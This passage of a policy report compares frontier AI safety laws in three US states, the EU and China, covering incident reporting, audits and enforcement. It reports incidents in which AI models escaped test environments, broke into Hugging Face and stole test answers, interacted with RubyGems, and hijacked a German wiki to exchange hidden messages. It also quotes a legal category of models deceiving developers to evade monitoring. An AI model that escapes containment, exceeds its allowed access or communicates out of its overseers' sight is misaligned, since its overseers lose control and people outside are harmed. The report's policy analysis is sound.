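Under the law, a company "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to METR for testing would not count, but giving it to banks so they can find flaws in their own software probably would. The report is therefore due when the trusted partners get the model, which can be weeks before the public does.

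SB 53 also covers models that only employees use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that the act adopts some of California's key definitions. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement covers the company's identity, contacts and ownership,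 and the department does not have to approve the model.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

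| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
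| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Regulator's approval before launch | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A developer could therefore report that its model gives dangerous help with hacking and launch it the same day, if its own framework allowed the launch.

The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer in California. SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to.

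### Holding a company to its own framework

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

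The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but gives little guidance on how specific it must be, and the attorney general can enforce precise promises more easily than vague ones.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends the law's basic design. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be wrong, and that the companies have most of the expertise. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

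Verification is the less developed half of this design. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives documents to review but has no power to demand a model or send testers into a company. Illinois fills part of this gap with auditors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must assess whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state also requires auditors to be competent and screens them for conflicts of interest. But the developer hires the auditor, and confirming that a company followed its framework does not show that the framework was good enough.

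### Why the states' reporting duty missed the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
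- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), New York and Illinois use the same definition. Their paper, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applies it to the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and stole the answers to the test. The first three categories did not apply because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion.

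Whether the fourth applies is less clear. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but it is unclear whether they hid what they were doing or just used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an escape, so the incident arguably meets that part of the definition. A materially increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to show, because the damage was so limited. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

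Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to work out whether a model deceived anyone or how serious the danger was, but the law requires one only if the company already knows. The reports also require little detail. For example, companies filling in New York's form give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behavior and safety failures even when nobody has been harmed, and would let officials investigate further.

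State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

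#### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule, according to a summary by Carahsoft.

If the states' definitions covered the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the difference between their reporting deadlines would matter. Anthropic identified the incidents by July 24. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have expired on July 27, and California's on August 8. The account Anthropic published on July 30 could have met California's deadline, but Anthropic would have needed to report earlier in New York and Illinois.

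A shorter deadline does not make a company discover an incident sooner. Anthropic discovered the January break-in only in August, so neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline would have made much difference. A duty to search test records regularly would have helped more, but none of the states' deadlines creates one.

SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that summary lists no incidents for a year in which several companies' models broke into real systems, that will be good evidence that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow.

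### What the European Union requires

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. This can give officials notice long before release. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly over 100 days, would pass the European threshold on day 5 and have to notify the Commission by day 19, with most of the training still to come. It would pass California's threshold on day 50, but its transparency report wouldn't be due until release.

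Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the model against theft, and to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that developers must have advanced models evaluated before placing them on the European market. But the developer carries out or arranges that evaluation and does not need the Commission to approve the result.

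Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of more detailed commitments, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories write a safety framework before release. For each model, they also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining the risks, the tests and why they consider the model safe enough to release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Europeans could then be using the model for up to three weeks before officials had the full report.

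#### Incident reports in practice

Article 55 of the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

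OpenAI has not always met this duty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say it told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in and argue that the Act required it to. But the EU has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

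In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident without "undue delay".

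The wiki case also fits the Code's deadlines poorly, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. Arnold and Llerena found that under American state laws, a model can behave in a worrying way without causing the kind of damage that triggers a deadline. European law has a weaker form of the same problem.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, access and evaluate models, and require a developer to correct any failure to comply. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. It may fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the only violation is supplying incomplete information.

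A regulation in force since August 10 sets out how developers must provide access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it opens and closes a case that could end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The developer can see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings in writing, then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce any fine. Anthropic had none of these protections before the June export order took effect.

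The Commission's staff may struggle to use these powers quickly. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe report by Pisonero Hernández. Virkkunen said the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models, aiming to have it ready by 2027. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs more political backing, money and expertise to act immediately.

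Withdrawing a model is also a limited remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can shut down one model and carry on with another. He thought regulators should focus on preventing the next incident, for instance by restricting a model's internet access until the company fixed the problem.

#### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

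The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The consultancy Nemko Digital notes that the Commission also asked how companies follow up on outside evaluators' recommendations.

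OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's break-ins, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Officials asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organization based in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October.

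On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a formal case by December 6.

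#### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The companies' best defense is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. The break-ins happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on sale. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

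The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally. Recital 97, in the Act's introductory text, supports this side. It discusses models used purely for internal processes and states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a recital only guides the reading of the articles and cannot override an exemption in them.

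The exemption does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for deliberate tests of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep its models in a closed environment, so this exception does not seem to apply, even to a model that attacks real companies.

The Commission has a simpler argument in OpenAI's case. The second model in the break-in was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, the first day of the hacking that Hugging Face recorded. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it is hard to see how tests of Sol after that date would qualify. For the unreleased model, the Commission would have to win the broader argument. Bloomberg's sources suggested it could do so by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

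If the companies' reading prevails, European law will not cover harm done during testing, and neither does the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409.

### China's clearance before launch

China's rules apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. In practice, these services include most public chatbots.

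The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside firm, then submits the results to the CAC's provincial office. That office checks the documents and tries out the service before passing the case to the national office. If the CAC is satisfied, it publishes the service's name and filing number. Under the measures this is a filing, but it works much like a license because a covered service cannot lawfully open without it.

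#### What the assessment tests

A technical document from February 2024 set out what providers should test, and a national standard adopted its main requirements in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable.

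Another test checks whether a service refuses too little or too much. The provider asks at least 300 questions that the service should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The service passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might tell its users. Unlike UK AISI's tests, these tests do not measure whether a model can break into a corporate network, so clearance is weak evidence that a model is free of the dangers that worried American officials in 2026.

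#### Time, numbers and exemptions

The measures set no deadline for the review, and Chinese law firms commonly advise clients to allow several months. Officials have 30 working days to handle a related filing that describes the service's algorithm, once the documents are complete. The CAC had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

Companies and research institutes do not need clearance for models they do not offer to the public, so, as in Europe, a developer can test and use a powerful model internally without going through the review. An app that only connects to a cleared model can use a lighter registration with the provincial office.

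A provider can lose a filing it obtained with false documents, and regulators can suspend a service for serious violations. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added a general article that calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but it did not replace the filing procedure.

#### Reporting

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Chinese providers that discover illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. They must also report users who use the service for illegal activities, a legal duty close to what Anthropic promised the US Commerce Department. The Chinese duty covers a great deal of political speech, so this kind of rule can serve censorship as well as security.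 Since November 2025, operators of computer networks in China have also had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours.

### The three systems compared

| | Three US states | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In California, training with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people |
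| Timing | Report before or at release | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; safety report around release | Clearance before public launch |
| Reviewer | The developer; in Illinois also an auditor from 2028 | The developer; the AI Office may run its own evaluation | The provider or a hired firm, then the CAC |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Generally four hours for significant cybersecurity incidents |
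| Power to stop a release | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; use before release is disputed | Refusal of clearance; suspension |
| Appeal | The attorney general must sue to collect a fine, so a court decides | Written reply, access to the file, EU courts | General administrative review and lawsuits; no special procedure |

Suppose an American developer gives a model to trusted partners on March 31, 2027, and plans to release it to the public on April 28. On April 20 an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak for hacking.

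In the three states, the developer can launch the model. It should have published its transparency report by March 31, when the partners began using the model. A jailbreak that nobody has exploited is not a critical safety incident. However, if the developer's framework promises to fix such flaws before launch, California could fine it for launching without doing so.

In Europe, the AI Office will have known about the model for months and could ask the developer to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. But it would have eight days to learn of the jailbreak, assess it and act, and the developer might argue that officials cannot restrict a model that is not yet on the market. The office would have a stronger legal case on April 29, but by then the public, including criminals, would already have access.

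The Cyberspace Administration of China could withhold clearance indefinitely. It probably would not do so over a jailbreak that lets users get help with hacking, because its tests focus on forbidden content.
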